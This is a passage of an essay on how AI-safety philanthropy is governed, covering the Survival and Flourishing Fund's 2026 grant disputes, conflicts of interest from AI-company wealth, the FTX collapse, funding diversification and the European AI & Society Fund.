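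Giving What We Can is somewhat encouraged by the LTFF managers' decision to give the new fund about $1 million that they could have granted themselves. The decision is weak evidence, since Parikh led the LTFF and advises the new fund. A few paragraphs on each of the new fund's first grants would be more useful to donors.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 dispute

To get money through SFF, a project needs a recommendation from an evaluator, a funder, and the cooperation of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that organises the rounds and handles the grants. In 2026 SFC refused to process some applications that evaluators had recommended.

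During the round, SFF tried several rules on who could receive money, some of them meant to stop a large share going to advocacy. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by one of the evaluators, calls these rules confusing and says they wasted evaluators' time and might exclude good projects. Evaluators also had about 200 proposals to read, up from about 120 the year before.

SFC then set up an advisory panel for grants whose possible harms were in dispute. It invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and nine agreed to take part. It asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), early messages to Speculators and evaluators wrongly described the panel as a voting body that could approve or veto grants, because of confusion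 within SFC about its role. Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, took responsibility for the error.

By July the evaluator's criticisms were public. A second evaluator endorsed them and added that SFF had suggested not writing about the issue that worried them most until September, when it would have a final policy. Ashkie did not discuss the eligibility policies in his reply, but he corrected several claims about the software and workload. He pointed out, for example, that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and that Speculators had approved over $8 million in faster grants in April and May.

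On 9 September Ashkie acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and confirmed that SFC had not gone ahead with some of the recommended applications. SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. Three days later it withdrew its recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth after learning of public statements by him that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a speculation grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. SFF's published total for the round fell by about $1.4 million in the first half of October, though this withdrawal may explain only part of the drop.

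### SFC's reasons and its power to refuse

SFC takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps to make, so it wants to be free to refuse those it expects to do more harm than good. It doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. If AI causes more chaos in the coming years, SFC expects to refuse more grants and consult the panel more often.

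The rule on public debate is much vaguer than the rule on violence, which is easy to defend and fairly easy to apply. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) reports that Tallinn, SFF's founding funder, has warned that humanity could face extinction within years without regulation and has called for a moratorium on developing the most powerful models. A campaign group that repeated these statements on posters might seem responsible to one reader and inflammatory to another. Applicants need examples of what SFC would refuse, preferably before they spend days on an application.

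SFC holds the veto rather than the panel. Having one named company take responsibility for a refusal is better than leaving it to a panel vote, particularly as panel members may compete with the applicants. SFC prefers advice from organisations working in the same area as the proposed grant, which know the subject best but may also want money from the same donors.

Only four panel members have agreed to be identified: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC usually tells evaluators and Speculators how many opinions were positive or negative, but only its own staff and the funders can see who gave which. This lets members speak freely, but it also means a rejected applicant can't find out whether a rival objected. SFC could keep the names secret and still send applicants the substance of the objections, with a week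 to reply before it decides.

*Advisory panel at CEA* announced a panel to advise the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) on problems in the effective altruism community. It said that the panel's members would not vote and that CEA's trustees would make the final decisions. One member worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so an employee of a funder was advising one of its grantees.

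Wentworth's case is a warning to other grantees about when a grant is safe to spend. The Future of Life Institute, another funder of work on AI risk, once gave a prospective grantee a letter of intent and then rejected the proposal after further checks. It explained publicly that the letter wasn't binding and that it approves a grant only when both sides sign a formal contract. SFF's announcement was a recommendation to funders, who could also still change their minds, so an organiser who resigns from a job on the day of such an announcement is taking a real risk.

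### Money from AI companies and their owners

A funder can depend on the AI industry. Companies may pay for research directly, as they did through the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. A company that supports research on scheming by AI agents may still be uncomfortable with a finding that would delay a product. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience team.

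Tallinn's position is different because he invests in Anthropic and also funds efforts to restrict companies like it. His stated priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches. These would probably reduce the value of his shares, so his giving doesn't seem intended to protect them. His ability to give may still depend on how well AI companies do.

Donations from staff are harder to judge. Employees can disagree with their employer and give to its critics. But if most of a fund's donors own shares in one company, the fund's managers know that a damaging report about that company could reduce their funding, even if no donor mentions it.

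In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger rejected the idea that Coefficient had become the "Anthropic Foundation", though Smith described it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger said Coefficient lacked the personal stakes others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said Coefficient shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of his colleagues.

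In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million in November 2025, so Redwood could risk losing OpenAI's goodwill. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) connects Redwood's funding to the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic's staff come to supply much of Coefficient's money, OpenAI could complain that its investigator depends on its main competitor's shareholders. Outsiders would then have less reason to trust Redwood's work, even if the work itself were the same.

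### Giving away the shares

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started, also invest in some for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity. In October 2026 Coefficient said that by default the two donate their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies that their AI policy grants might affect.

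For example, suppose Coefficient invests $10 million in a start-up that tests AI models, and a new law then makes such tests compulsory. If the shares become worth $50 million, the malaria charity gains $40 million and Coefficient gains nothing directly. Coefficient could still benefit indirectly, because it already gives to the charity and might give less if the shares did well, but that is a much weaker incentive than owning them.

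Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of such investments by the end of 2027, according to an account by the Against Malaria Foundation that Manifund cites. Nobody knows what the shares will eventually be worth. The policy covers what Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in but not where their donors' fortunes come from, which matters more as Coefficient looks for donors who became rich through AI.

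### What Astralis refuses

The Astralis Foundation has a stricter donor rule, which excludes major AI companies and their employees, among others. It gives up a lot of potential funding, since Anthropic's staff alone may have tens of billions of dollars to donate. But the rule also means that its grantees don't have to explain a connection to companies they may want to see regulated.

The rule doesn't cover everyone who might profit from AI. Its list leaves out investors in AI companies and Astralis's partners. The Astralis Foundation ran its call on middle powers with Macroscopic, which makes for-profit investments in the areas it cares about. Readers of the rule may therefore assume more separation from commercial interests than exists.

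Astralis is also less open than some funders that accept industry money. Its website gives no totals for its grants, so outsiders have had to take its figures from job adverts. Manifund lists its donations and grants publicly but makes no such promise about donors. A small group that wants to know whose money it would be taking needs both a public list of donations and a promise about donors.

### The FTX collapse

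FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its Future Fund had started giving only that year and was already one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. The fund's staff resigned the day before the filing and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. People who had left jobs or hired staff because of those promises had to find other money within weeks.

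Money already received was also at risk, because American bankruptcy law allows the people winding up a failed company to seek the return of some of its past payments. Effective Ventures, which then housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to return nearly $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A volunteer group could not have survived a demand to repay a year's income, even if it had spent the money as agreed.

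The fraud damaged the reputations even of groups that had received little or no money from it, and organisers everywhere had to explain something they had played no part in. A university department that has just started working with a new group has little reason to look closely at where the group's money came from when it is easier to stop answering emails.

Open Philanthropy invited some of the affected grantees to apply for funding, which helped them in the short term but left the field more dependent on one source. A funder can also withdraw without any scandal. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several of the smaller subjects it had supported, and the organisations working on them had to look for other funding even though their work hadn't changed.

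### How a second funder buys time

A group that spends $10,000 a month and has $30,000 saved can survive for three months if its only funder leaves. SFF's main round took more than five months in 2026, so the group would have closed before hearing the result. If the lost funder had supplied only half its budget, the group would need $5,000 a month from savings and could last six months, long enough for almost any of the field's funders to decide.

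This works only if the second funder's money comes from a separate source. A group with grants from both BlueDot and Kairos has two contracts and two contacts, but Coefficient is a major funder of both. Organisers should therefore ask where a funder's money comes from before counting that funder as a second source.

SFF's matching pledges are meant to help by giving other donors a reason to contribute. Its funders promise to add to whatever a grantee raises elsewhere, up to a limit. If they offer two dollars for every outside dollar, up to $80,000, a group that raises $40,000 ends up with $120,000, two-thirds of which still comes from SFF's funders. The evaluator who criticised the 2026 round thought the idea was fine but called its execution "a mess", partly because evaluators got the details only at the end.

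Some local money also helps a group's standing, even if it could never replace the main grant. A group in São Paulo that gets $5,000 from a Brazilian university and $95,000 from California still depends on California for most of its money, but it can show a ministry that somebody in Brazil has examined its work and chosen to pay for part of it. A group with only foreign money has to establish its local standing in other ways, such as by publishing its budget and letting local members choose its subjects.

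### The European AI & Society Fund

A group of foundations shares control of the European AI & Society Fund. It pays organisations in Europe to influence AI policy in the public interest and to hold companies and governments accountable for harms. Its grantees mostly work on problems such as surveillance and workers' rights, so it overlaps only partly with funds that focus on catastrophic risk.

The European AI & Society Fund gives every contributing foundation a place on its steering committee, which helps to set strategy. The fund had 17 partners in late 2025, and its co-chairs came from Luminate and Germany's Stiftung Mercator. A team of five runs it from within the Network of European Foundations. The fund's annual income has grown from €1.5 million to €5.5 million since 2020, and in that time it has awarded €10.5 million to more than 65 organisations in 26 countries. If all the partners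 gave equally, losing one would cut the fund's income by about 6%.

Open calls let organisations without contacts in the field apply for funding. The European AI & Society Fund distributed €2.4 million in new money in 2025. One of its calls, on holding people accountable for harmful uses of AI, attracted 325 proposals and led to 15 grants, according to the fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). Almost three-quarters of the applicants were social justice organisations whose main subject wasn't technology. An evaluator who relied on contacts in AI would have found few of them. But the other 310 applicants did a lot of work without getting a grant.

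The fund also leaves many decisions to its grantees. Some grants are unrestricted, which lets an organisation change its plans when politics change. In 2025 the fund added a €10,000 fund for joint responses to new problems. Several organisations used it to oppose facial recognition and other biometric surveillance at Pride marches in Hungary. The fund offers grants of €5,000 for training and wellbeing, and 29 grantees asked for one that year.

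Even so, the fund answers mainly to its donors. The steering committee consists of foundations, and its published description lists no seats for grantees or people affected by AI. A migrant wrongly flagged by an automated system may benefit from a grantee's lawsuit but has no formal say in whether the fund supports another. The committee's main advantage over a single donor is that a foundation with an unusual view has to persuade the others.

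A field-building fund for AI safety could copy the committee and the open calls fairly easily, but it would have a harder time finding 17 foundations whose money doesn't come from the same few technology fortunes.

### Elected control, speed and secrecy

Berger defends philanthropy's independence from majorities. He thinks it should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but wouldn't win a vote and have no obvious market. AI safety was such a cause ten years ago, when most people would have found it strange and an elected committee would probably have refused to fund it.

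This is a good defence of paying for unpopular research. It works less well for grants that aim to change laws, because a law also binds people who disagree with the donors. Legislators still have to pass the law, which gives the public some protection. But a donor who pays for most of the experts on one side of a debate can influence what legislators hear long before they vote.

Elections would bring their own problems, because someone would have to decide who could vote. If the voters were members of existing AI safety groups, Berkeley and London would have far more voters than Ibadan, and the result would mostly reflect the preferences of people already in the field. If grantees could choose the grantmakers, established organisations would have a reason to vote for people who would keep funding them. A random sample of citizens would avoid both problems, but its members would need time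 and help to judge a proposal on detecting deception in language models.

Speed matters most for small grants. BlueDot decides on a Rapid Grant in about five days, and no committee of volunteers could vote on more than a thousand of them a year. Some work also needs secrecy. An organisation that helps whistleblowers, or arranges private talks between American and Chinese researchers, can't explain its plans to a public meeting.

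These objections don't apply to a fund's grantmaking rules. Groups could elect two members of a network's board, for example, without slowing any decisions. A fund could ask past applicants once a year to comment on its eligibility rules, and publish its reply. ENAIS and similar networks are a good place to try elected seats, because they already know who their members are and have little money for members to dispute.

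Appeals would be useful in a few cases, such as when a fund blocks or withdraws a grant that its own evaluators have recommended. SFC's panel reviewed at most 35 disputed proposals. An independent reviewer who spent three hours on each would need about 105 hours, and far less if only the refused applicants could appeal. The reviewer could read confidential material without publishing it, and would need only the power to make SFC reconsider and give reasons. Funders would keep the final say over their money, and applicants would at least find out what had gone wrong.
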